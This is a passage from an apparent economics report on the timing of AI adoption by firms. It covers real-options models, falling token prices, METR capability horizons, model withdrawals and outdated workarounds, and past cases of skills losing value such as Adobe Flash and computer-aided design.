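Information about a tool also has to come from firms that did not wait. Mariotti (1992) modelled a group of firms in which the first to adopt a technology reveals its quality to the others. Each firm would rather let another go first, even though delay makes the eventual gain worth less. In the equilibrium Mariotti studied, there is some chance that no firm ever adopts the technology, even if it is good.

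### When better versions keep arriving

In the models so far, the firm is unsure about one technology. A buyer of AI tools may instead know quite well what the current tool does but not when a better one will come out.

Suppose a tool costs 100 to install and earns 20 a year indefinitely. At a 10% discount rate those earnings are worth 200, so the NPV is 100. A better tool, which would also cost 100, is equally likely to come out at any moment, and the average wait for it is two years. If the firm can install only one tool, it should wait if the better one would earn more than 22 a year. An improvement of more than 10% justifies the wait because the firm would otherwise be tied to the worse tool forever. Weiss (1994) modeled firms that know neither the date nor the size of the next improvement and can pay for information about it, and found that the larger the improvement a firm anticipates,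 the more inclined it is to suspend its decision about the present technology.

Most firms can replace a tool by paying for installation again. Suppose the next tool is good enough that the firm will certainly switch. Whether it waits or starts now, it will own the next tool from the same date and pay the same price for it. Starting now therefore makes sense only if the present tool earns back its own cost before the next one arrives. If the present tool earns *v* a year and λ is the expected number of arrivals per year, the condition is

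*v*/(*r* + λ) > *I*.

With an average wait of two years, λ is 0.5, so a tool that costs 100 to set up must earn more than 60 a year to be worth adopting now, while one that costs 5 must earn more than 3. Once the expected improvement is large enough to justify switching later, its exact size does not affect this decision, so a firm that expects a much better tool in two years may still gain by using a modest one until then.

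In Balcer and Lippman's (1984) model, a firm knows what the current technology is worth but not when a better one will appear, and the announcement of a new discovery can lead it to put off adopting the current one. Under the condition above, if an announcement shortens the expected wait from five years to one, the yearly earnings needed to justify a cost of 100 rise from 30 to 110. A tool that earns 50 a year was therefore worth installing before the announcement but is not worth installing afterwards.

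Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal timing of technology adoption*, combined uncertainty about when new technologies arrive with uncertainty about how much they improve. In their model, technologies never become worse, and the firm adopts as soon as the best one available passes a threshold. For a firm that can adopt only once, this threshold is higher than under the NPV test. For a firm with several chances to switch, they concluded that the threshold was the same as under the NPV test, so such a firm could ignore the option value of waiting. Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos (2015), in *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty*, report that Doraszelski (2001) found an error in this work. After the correction, such a firm should also wait longer than the NPV test implies. This is important for AI because firms expect to switch tools repeatedly.

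Doraszelski also distinguished between the invention of a technology and its later refinement, and argued that firms may wait to adopt it until it is advanced enough. This could explain a delay in the steel industry that Hoppe describes. The basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel, dates from 1949, but no major US producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2% of US steel capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. Its spread shows that the furnace was generally profitable in the end, but not whether producers in the 1950s were sensibly waiting for a better version or were simply slow.

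Most of these models assume that new technologies arrive at a constant average rate, which describes AI releases poorly. *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (2015), by Hagspiel and colleagues, instead lets the rate change if no new technology appears within a certain period after the last one. When the time between arrivals varies more but has the same average, firms invest earlier if they expect the rate to rise and later if they expect it to fall. If the length of the period before the change is unknown, more uncertainty about it makes firms invest sooner, the opposite of the standard real-options result.

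Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos cite another exception, a 2014 model by Chronopoulos and Siddiqui in which uncertainty about whether future versions will become available may hasten investment in the current one. Grenadier and Weiss (1997) had already shown that a firm may adopt a technology even though more valuable ones may follow. Uncertainty about the future of AI is therefore not enough to justify delay. It strengthens the case for waiting if the doubt is whether today's system will be worth the investment, but may weaken it if the doubt is when or whether a successor will arrive.

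### Whether firms wait because of uncertainty about AI

Few firms in the surveys described earlier say they are holding out for better AI, but uncertainty may still affect their investment. According to Tewari's summary of *Awaiting the Prompt?* (Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the public launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the option to wait, since exposed firms had the most to learn about what AI would do to their business. Comparing more exposed with less exposed firms rules out causes that affected both groups equally, but not causes that hit the exposed firms harder, as the rapid rise in interest rates at the time may have done.

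*The Option Value of Waiting* (Yue and Zhou, 2025) examines how AI investment, exposure to uncertainty and organisational learning relate to firms' market valuations. Tewari cites this paper and work by Gandhi and colleagues as evidence that uncertainty can suppress irreversible investment and make waiting more valuable. But a valuation reflects what investors think a firm should do, and its managers may delay for other reasons.

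Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, a paper from the UK's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), studied whole economies instead of individual firms. Reyes started with 34,187 articles about AI from January 1979 to April 2025 and kept only news reports from 20 outlets in the US, the UK and the euro area. An article counted towards an index of AI uncertainty if it contained at least one word each about AI, the economy and uncertainty. The index rose sharply around the introduction of GPT-4 in March 2023, a US executive order on AI that October and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

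Reyes then estimated what happens after an unexpected rise in the index. Share prices fall sharply and stay down. Hours worked fall temporarily and wages fall for longer, but employment and industrial production decline only a little and soon recover. Firms seem to keep their staff and give them less work, which fits the theory because dismissing trained people is harder to reverse than cutting their hours. The fall in wages fits the theory less well. One interpretation Reyes offers is that workers bargain less successfully when they can't judge their prospects elsewhere.

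An index of this kind cannot easily distinguish uncertainty from bad news. Reyes counted "risk" as a sign of uncertainty, so an article predicting that AI will probably destroy jobs could qualify even if its writer had few doubts. Reyes tried to statistically separate news about how good or bad AI's effects would be from news about how uncertain they were. Even if this succeeded, the main results are about share prices, work and output, so they don't show whether firms postponed buying AI.

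Two other studies suggest that firms facing uncertainty do more than hold back. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms* (2025) measured each firm's exposure to AI risk from transcripts of its quarterly calls with investors. Firms with higher exposure kept more cash, as one would expect if they wanted to be able to act later, but they also filed more AI patents and made more AI-specific investments. This is closer to the case that Crouzet and Eberly describe, in which firms have to invest to learn. However, firms that already invest heavily in AI may simply talk more about its risks.

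*Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies* reports that firms adjust planned investments in AI or green technology according to how the stock market reacts to the announcement. They are more likely to do so when they face greater uncertainty and when investors know the technology well. These firms use the time between announcing a plan and paying for it to learn what investors think. They are using an option, but this kind of delay differs from postponing AI adoption until the next generation of tools.

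Tewari argues that a credible test of the theory would need records of individual AI projects over time, showing when each moved from trial to deployment and what it earned. Existing evidence is consistent with uncertainty making firms more cautious about some commitments. There is much weaker evidence that they delay AI for that reason, and it can't show whether the firms that delayed were better off.

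### When a delay is not a real option

A manager can describe almost any delay as "keeping our options open". In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) objected to using "option" this loosely. In Tewari's summary of their conditions, a firm holds a real option only if it has a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make.

A firm that postpones buying AI can usually buy it later, since most of the products are openly sold, but perhaps not on the same terms. Tewari notes that a firm that delays can lose access to customers, rights to data or scarce specialists who could install the system. An accountancy firm that waits until every competitor wants the same contractor may pay 130 for a job that costs 100 today. In the two-outcome example, that increase alone would cancel the entire 13.6.

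The possible loss from waiting is also easy to underestimate, because it does not appear in any budget. A firm that buys a failed system has an invoice for 100, but nothing records the 30 it would have earned from a useful system during a year of waiting. That loss is limited only if the firm sets a maximum time to wait.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. In the example, waiting is worth 13.6 only because the firm will look at the results in a year, buy the system if it is worth 130 and refuse it if it is worth 80. If the partners have already promised the system to their staff and will buy it next year whatever they learn, waiting is worth only 4.5, since they will make 30 or lose 20 with equal odds. If nobody returns to the question, waiting is worth nothing. Tewari recommends that a firm running a trial of AI specify in advance which results would lead it to deploy the system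 and which would lead it to stop. A firm that is waiting without a trial needs the same two criteria and a date on which somebody will check them.

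## How fast AI tools and the work built on them go out of date

How soon the partners should look again depends on how quickly AI tools go out of date. A model answers as well on its last day as on its first, so it loses value only when something better or cheaper appears or its developer withdraws it. The work a firm builds on a model can lose value for other reasons too, and at quite different speeds.

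### What a firm stands to lose

| Part of the system | What makes it obsolete | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | A better or cheaper model, or withdrawal by the developer | Mainly customers who paid in advance |
| Prompting tricks | A model that does the same thing unprompted, or reacts differently to the wording | The worker who learned them |
| A fine-tuned model | A general model that does the job as well, or withdrawal of the model underneath | The firm that paid for the training |
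| Software that makes up for a model's weaknesses | A model without those weaknesses | Whoever wrote it, either the firm or its supplier |
| A connection to company data | A change in the firm's databases or in the AI product | Usually the firm |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular job, such as an accountancy firm's past letters to clients. The software around a model, which developers call a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools, divides up long jobs and checks the results.

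### The price of a fixed level of performance

Developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The research institute Epoch AI measured how fast the price of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks (standard tests) fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, halving about every ten weeks. For other scores, the yearly fall ranged from nine-fold to 900-fold. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025. The steepest falls came near the end of that period, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

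Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found slower price declines within classes of model than Epoch AI found at constant performance. Token prices fell about 600-fold overall between 2020 and 2026, but they took 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. One likely reason is that the models in each of Du's classes kept getting better, while Epoch AI held performance constant. Buyers of economy models therefore got better models as well as lower prices per token.

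When prices fall, customers who pay by the month or by use gain, while those who spent money in advance to avoid the old price lose. Suppose the accountancy firm pays $2,000 a month for a large general model that sorts clients' letters. For $20,000, it could fine-tune a small model to do the same work for $200 a month. At constant prices, it would recover the $20,000 in about 11 months. If the price of the general model's level of performance halves every 1.10 years, recovering the money would take about 19 months. If that price falls 40-fold a year, the firm would never spend more than about $6,500 in total on general models for this job, so fine-tuning would lose money however long the firm used the small model.

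Prices fall only for capabilities that already exist. The newest models can be expensive to use because they often do more computation for each answer, although Epoch AI has published an argument that this expense is temporary because the price of any given capability drops so quickly. A firm can expect its bill to shrink if it needs only last year's capability, but its bill may grow if it insists on the best capability available at the time.

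### How quickly models outgrow a workaround

The best-known measure of progress in AI capabilities comes from METR, which tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to those times. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023.

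These figures give a rough idea of how long a workaround will stay useful. Suppose the accountancy firm has an eight-hour job, but its model is reliable enough only on steps of up to an hour, so the firm pays for software that splits the job into eight steps. That software would become unnecessary after three doublings, which take 13 months at the faster rate and 19 at the slower one. If the job took two hours, one doubling would be enough, and the software might last four months. If the model can already do the whole job, a longer horizon makes no existing software obsolete.

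The recent measurements are very imprecise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

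The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. However, raising the horizon by the same multiple may not always be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Software that divided half-hour jobs into short steps would have become unnecessary sooner than the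 average doubling time implied.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with complete instructions and results a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If accountancy is more like the work at these companies than like METR's tests, the firm's eight-step software could stay useful for well over 19 months.

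### Whether progress has become faster

In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

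METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well it applies to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

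The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread begun in 2024. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have had the same one-off gain at a different time, in which case nobody should expect the pace to keep doubling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found a speed-up on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

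A second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found an even sharper change at OpenAI. It used the company's figures on how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements within a few months. If so, the sudden improvement was a one-time gain. Broader capability indices show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better prediction may not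 improve results by as much.

AI models affect customers only once developers sell them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding but says that, on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The stronger evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, which cannot make an accountancy firm's software obsolete until the firm or its competitors can use them.

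The disagreement matters for a firm that has to pay for setup again with each new tool. In the earlier example, a tool that cost 100 to set up and was replaced after two years on average had to earn more than 60 a year. That threshold rises to 80 if replacements arrive 1.4 times as fast, and to 105 if they arrive 1.9 times as fast. An index can rise faster without replacements speeding up in proportion, so these figures are better used to test how much the firm's plan depends on the pace.

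### When developers withdraw a model

A user who is happy with an old model can ignore better ones until the developer switches the old one off. In January 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Opus from its programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to access its models, 22 months after release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lasted 16 months there, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lasted 12. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5, offered only as a preview, from its API in July 2025 after less than five months. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice.

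New models arrive more often than old ones are retired. Between April 2025 and April 2026, METR added measurements for six successive OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. A firm could have skipped most of them, but it could not have kept using one model for as long as an ordinary accounting system lasts.

When a provider withdraws a model, someone who types questions into a chatbot may notice little more than a different name on the screen. A firm whose software sends client documents to that model has to test the replacement and fix whatever no longer works. Any fine-tuned version of the withdrawn model usually becomes unavailable too, although the firm can keep the training examples and reuse them. Firms can avoid forced withdrawals by running a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own computers, but they then have to maintain those computers.

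### Prompting tricks

Phrases that improve a chatbot's answers are among the easiest things to learn about it, and one of the best known is "think step by step". In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still worked by asking eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each in every condition.

The instruction modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning, but it also made their answers more variable. It helped reasoning models very little. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and fell by about three in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. A worker who had learned to add the phrase to every question would therefore have done better to drop it after moving to a reasoning model. Meincke and colleagues compared different models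 at one time and did not follow users through upgrades, but their results fit the idea that the trick lost value once developers had built the same behaviour into the model.

Some popular prompting tricks may have had little value even when they were new. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often advise users to give the chatbot a role, such as a world-class programmer. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes a test of such roles on six models, using graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The roles did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The test covered factual questions, and a role may still be useful for setting the tone of a letter.

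*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report in the series, showed that small changes in a prompt's wording, or in how the answers were scored, could make the same model look much better or worse. Somebody who tries a phrase five times and likes the results has therefore learned little about whether it works. A firm that relies on a carefully tuned prompt also needs to test it again with each new model, since the wording that helped the last one may not help the next.

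The loss per person is small. A phrase that takes five minutes to learn can be worth learning even if it becomes useless within months. People lose more by paying for a two-day course made up largely of such phrases.

### Software that a better model makes unnecessary

Software workarounds take more work to build than phrases in a prompt, and can go out of date as quickly. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. They added resets to the surrounding software, which cleared the text and let the model continue from a fresh start. When they ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months after Sonnet 4.5, the problem was gone and the resets were unnecessary.

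*The wAIt equation*, a 2026 counterpart to *The wait calculation* by a developer at a large technology company, criticises colleagues who build elaborate systems for coordinating AI agents. In the author's view, these systems exist only to get around the weaknesses of current models, and their builders must adjust them with each release. The author says several friends spent all of 2026 on such tools and delivered nothing to customers. Other engineers used AI in small steps, read the code it wrote and worked on their actual products, and still benefited from each new model.

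This is one developer's account of a few friends, and it includes no figures on what their tools cost or achieved. The developer praises engineers who use AI every day and put off only the software meant solely to compensate for a temporary weakness in it, so the advice is narrower than "wait for better AI".

Software that works around a model's weakness can still be worth writing if it saves more time than it took to write before the weakness disappears. A week's work on resets is worthwhile if it saves two weeks that failed jobs would have wasted over the next two months. The developer of a tool for sale has a harder problem, since customers may stop paying once the model can do the job alone. An accountancy firm that rents such a tool by the month leaves most of that risk with the supplier.

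Some of the upkeep is unavoidable for anyone who needs reliable results. Before measuring a new model, METR chooses a scaffold, tries it on a small set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs each task in a larger set six times. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but with broken tasks, restarts and checks for cheating, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A small firm would test far less but would still have to repeat the work whenever it changed models.

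### The hospital that changed its records system

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston stopped using an early AI system based on IBM's Watson. The hospital began working with IBM in 2012 on the system, which was meant to read patients' records and the medical literature and suggest treatments. By the time the University of Texas System audited the project in 2016, the hospital had spent about $62 million on outside suppliers, and doctors were not using the system to treat patients.

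The Watson system's connection to the hospital's data had certainly become obsolete. The developers had built it to work with the hospital's old electronic records, and nobody had updated it after the hospital moved to records software from the company Epic in 2016. A better AI model played no part in this, because ChatGPT was still six years away.

Obsolescence explains only part of the failure. The auditors found serious faults in how the hospital had chosen and paid its suppliers, and IBM had said the system was not ready for clinical use. The auditors gave no opinion on whether the system's medical advice was any good. Even if the old records had stayed in place, the hospital might not have had a useful system to connect to them.

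The hospital could have avoided much of its loss on Watson without foreseeing progress in AI or waiting a decade for today's more capable language models. It could have run a small trial with firm conditions for further payment, and postponed connecting Watson until it had settled on a records system. An accountancy firm that expects to replace its client database next year has the same reason to delay connecting AI tools to the current one, even if AI progress stops.

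### Changing the model and keeping the rest

Suppose the accountancy firm spends 100, again in thousands of dollars, on a system that answers clients' tax questions. It spends 40 on tidying its files and writing test questions with checked answers, 30 on connecting the files to the model, 20 on software workarounds for the model's weaknesses and 10 on prompts. A much better model then comes out, and the firm switches to it. It discards the workarounds, rewrites half the prompts for 5 and adjusts the connection for 3. The old model is now worthless to the firm, but work that accounted for 72 of the original 100 is still in use.

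That makes an early start much easier to justify. If the firm expects the better model in a year on average and would have to rebuild everything for it, the present system must earn more than 110 a year, at a 10% discount rate, to justify starting now. If 72 of the outlay survives the change, the system needs to earn only 38 a year, because a firm that waited would still have to pay for the files, the connection and the prompts later.

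The switch also brings a gain, because rapid progress can raise the value of most of what surrounds a model even as it destroys the value of the model itself. The tidy files and the connection now feed a better model, so they may be worth more than when the firm paid for them. Falling prices also help, unless the firm has signed a long contract at the old price.

All this depends on the firm being able to switch cheaply. If it had spent the 100 on fine-tuning a model that its supplier later withdrew, it might have kept little except the training examples. It would also lose more if it stored its files in a format that only one supplier's product could read, or if a regulator had to approve each new model. The test questions are especially useful because they let the firm find out within days whether a new model gives worse answers. Without them, it would have to learn that from its clients.

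## How fast skills lost value in earlier waves of technology

The accountancy firm can tell which parts of its system it can keep when it changes models, because it paid for each part separately. A worker's skills are not priced separately, so economists have to use pay, job advertisements or output to infer how fast those skills lose value. Most of their evidence comes from technologies older than chatbots, such as computer-aided design and Adobe Flash.

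### How to estimate a rate of loss

Suppose bookkeepers who know a certain accounting program earn 20% more than similar bookkeepers who don't, and eight years later they earn only 12% more. If the extra pay shrinks at a constant continuous rate δ, after *t* years it is e^(−δ*t*) times its original size. Here δ is ln(20/12)/8, or 6.4% a year, and the half-life is ln 2/δ, or 10.9 years. The equivalent yearly depreciation rate *d* is slightly lower than δ. It is 1 − e^(−δ), or 6.2%.

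The same conversion works for job advertisements, where the researcher tracks how often employers ask for a skill. Studies of factories use output instead. They assume that a factory's stock of experience *E* grows with each unit it makes and fades in between:

*E*ₜ = (1 − *d*) · *E*ₜ₋₁ + units made in the last period.

The researcher then looks for the value of *d* that best explains how much labour each unit took.

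These estimates mix several kinds of loss. A bookkeeper who hasn't opened the program for two years may have forgotten how to use it. Another may remember everything but work for an employer that has switched to a different program, so the skill is obsolete. A third may find that the program is still widely used but firms need fewer bookkeepers. Regular practice prevents forgetting, and learning the new program replaces the obsolete skill, but neither helps much when firms need fewer bookkeepers. The pay gap can also close without any of these losses, because other bookkeepers learn the program too.

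### The shrinking pay advantage of technical degrees

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), used data on both job advertisements and pay. They started with 22.7 million US advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which mentioned about 15,000 skills. For each occupation, they calculated the share of advertisements that mentioned each skill in each year, then added up the sizes of the changes, whether rises or falls. If the share of bookkeeping advertisements that mentioned spreadsheets rose from 50% to 60% and the share that mentioned typing fell from 40% to 10%, those two skills would add 0.4 to the total.

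The average total was 3.0, compared with 4.8 for computer jobs and 1.6 for school teachers. About 29% of job advertisements in 2019 listed at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in the same employer's advertisements for the same occupation in 2007. The share was 47% in computing and mathematics. Changes in specific software accounted for about a third of the skill turnover.

Employers asked for a new skill in about 41% of computing and engineering job advertisements, whether the job was for beginners or for people with 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for beginners' jobs to 24% for jobs that required at least four years' experience.

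Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker leaves college with skill *H*, learns an amount *a* each year, and loses a share Δ of the total each year as new tasks replace old ones. Earnings in year *t* are proportional to

(*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) · (1 − Δ)^(*t*−1).

Suppose *H* is 1 and *a* is 0.1. Ten years of learning would then double a worker's skill if none of it went out of date. With Δ at 2%, the worker earns 63% more after ten years than at the start. With Δ at 8%, the same worker earns 13% less, despite having learned just as much. Fast learners have the smallest advantage in fast-changing careers, because they can't accumulate what they learn.

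Deming and Noray used US Census Bureau surveys from 2009 to 2017 of graduates aged 23 to 50. They compared degrees leading to fast-changing jobs, such as computer science and engineering, with more general ones, such as biology and history. Leaving out education graduates, whose pay often follows fixed scales, they found that the faster-changing degrees paid 52% more at age 24 but only 16% more at age 50. This pay premium therefore declines at a continuous rate of ln(52/16)/26, or 4.5% a year, and halves about every 15 years.

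This figure is very sensitive to small changes in the comparison. With education graduates included, the advantage falls only from 30% to 20%, which gives a half-life of 44 years. An earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), reported that the return to applied STEM degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work, a half-life of under ten years. In the 2020 article, computer science and engineering graduates earn about 45% more than graduates in the comparison subjects early in their careers and still earn 33% more at age 50.

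None of these figures measures the half-life of a graduate's knowledge. Pay rose quickly with age for graduates in every subject, so the technical graduates were mostly losing their pay advantage over other graduates, not earning less. The surveys also compared different people at different ages. A 50-year-old engineer in 2017 had taken a different kind of course from a 24-year-old, and may have differed in other ways.

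Many technical graduates left technical work before their skills became obsolete. The share of computer science and engineering graduates working in those fields fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, and almost all of that decline corresponded to a move into management outside technical fields. Relative pay fell more steeply for those who stayed in technical jobs. Among graduates in other subjects who took such jobs, the pay advantage halved within a decade, from about 40% to 20%. The advantage grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields.

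The computer boom of the 1980s provides a second test. Deming and Noray used newspaper job advertisements and found that the rate of skill change in technical jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. The extra pay of technical workers aged 23 to 26, relative to older ones, rose from almost nothing to 18% and then 24%. It then fell to 8% in the mid-1990s, when change had slowed. Employers seem to have paid most for newly trained people when the tools were changing fastest.

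That parallel is an imperfect guide for a worker deciding about AI tools. The young engineers of 1985 had spent years at college learning the new methods, which a 45-year-old colleague could not easily do. With a new chatbot, an accountant of that age can start the same afternoon as a new graduate. Deming and Noray's estimates also cover everything a person brings to a technical career, from calculus to a particular programming language, so they are weak evidence about any single tool. The decline of one such tool gives a closer comparison.

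### Adobe Flash

Adobe Flash was a set of tools for making games, advertisements and interactive websites. Learning it properly took months or years. In April 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter announcing that iPhones and iPads would not support it. On a large online freelancing marketplace, the number of jobs requiring Flash fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015.

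Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, followed nearly 1,400 freelancers who had used Flash before the letter. They matched them with a similar number who had not used Flash but had worked and earned about as much on the site. The number of applicants per Flash job stayed about the same, and so did hourly pay. If Flash skills had simply lost their value, more specialists should have competed for each remaining job and accepted lower pay.

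Pay held up because workers left as fast as the jobs did. More freelancers were leaving Flash than entering it soon after the letter, while there was still plenty of Flash work, and newcomers to the site chose other skills. Horton and Tambe explain this with a model in which people work for two periods and are less productive in the first, while they learn. Someone who begins with a dying skill has to start again as a beginner in the second period. To attract that person, the dying skill must pay more than a lasting one by a factor of

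1 + β(1 − *y*)/*y*,

where *y* is a beginner's productivity as a fraction of an experienced worker's, and β is how much the person values next period's income compared with today's.

If *y* is 0.8 and β is 0.9, the dying skill must pay 22.5% more. If beginners are half as productive as experienced workers, it must pay 90% more, but if they are 95% as productive, it must pay less than 5% more. The last case is the closest to that of a chatbot that takes an afternoon to learn. A short future is a much less serious drawback for a skill that takes hours to learn than for one that takes years.

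The model also has a harsher outcome if demand falls far enough. No newcomers enter at any wage employers will pay, and the pay of those who remain drops to what they could earn as beginners elsewhere. With *y* at 0.8, that is 80% of an experienced worker's wage. The Flash market seems to have avoided this outcome because it shrank gradually and freelancers could anticipate the decline.

Although their hourly pay held steady, freelancers with some Flash experience worked about 10% fewer hours than the matched group in the months when they had work. For those who had worked only on Flash, the estimated gap was about 20%, and they also had to send more applications. These figures are imprecise, but the gap in hours showed no sign of closing over the following two years.

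A freelancer's other skills made a large difference. Those who already knew HTML5, the technology that took over much of Flash's role, worked more hours after the letter. Those who knew the programming languages Java or C++ earned more per hour than Flash freelancers who didn't. Freelancers whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products lost a significant number of hours. Experience with Flash also raised pay on other kinds of jobs, but by less than experience in those jobs did.

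Age mattered too. Horton and Tambe divided the freelancers into three groups by years since leaving education. The group longest out of education lost both pay and hours, while the youngest group, if anything, gained. Younger freelancers began to ask for more money for Flash jobs than for other work, but the oldest did not, presumably because they had fewer years left to use a new skill. In the published version of the paper, Horton and Tambe (2025) suggest that employers might benefit from matching older workers with older technologies.

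Flash resembles an AI tool in that one company's decision made it obsolete, much as a developer can withdraw a model, and the work it was used for continued with other tools. But the freelancers were unusually well placed to adjust, because they were not tied to one employer and could learn a new skill by taking small paid jobs. In a survey of 186 former Flash developers, most of those who had adapted did so mainly through such jobs, which they considered much more useful than books or classes. An employee whose firm uses only one AI product has fewer such opportunities.

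### Older architects and computer-aided design

Architects' skills lost value even though none of their tools disappeared. In *The Economics of Has-beens*, MacDonald and Weisbach (2004) modelled workers who learn the current technology when young and later find it uneconomic to update their skills. Younger workers with better tools then produce more and drive down the price of everyone's work.

Suppose a hand-drawn house design sells for $10,000 and an architect produces ten a year, for an income of $100,000. Computer-aided design then lets younger architects produce 15 a year, and the price falls to $7,000. The younger architects now earn $105,000, while an older one who still sells ten designs earns $70,000 despite being as skilled and as fast as before.

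The damage depends on how many new customers the lower price attracts. If it attracted many, the price would not have to fall so far. But people buy architects' designs almost entirely when they plan to build, and cheaper designs don't lead to much more building. Washington University's *Advances in technology impact value of workers’ skills* describes how a fairly small number of younger architects took over much of the market, until the average older architect earned less than a typical younger colleague.

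The example of the architects illustrates the theory, but their incomes can't be used to calculate a depreciation rate for drawing by hand. The model also assumes that older workers will not update their skills, so it can't show how many could have learned the software with a reasonable amount of time and money. That assumption fits AI tools less well than early design software, at least for tools people can learn in hours.

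The part about prices fits accountancy well, because a household needs only one tax return a year however cheap returns become. If most firms used AI to prepare returns faster and cut their fees, a firm that had waited would lose income even though its work was as good as ever. Waiting would have kept the firm free to choose a tool but would not have protected its fees.

In MacDonald and Weisbach's model, fewer young people enter a field if one advance makes further advances more likely, because they can expect to become has-beens in turn. If the advance is a one-off, they can enjoy its benefits for longer. Workers considering AI tools face the same question of whether more advances will follow, although they can revise their answer every few months instead of once in a career.

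### New technology and the earnings of exposed workers

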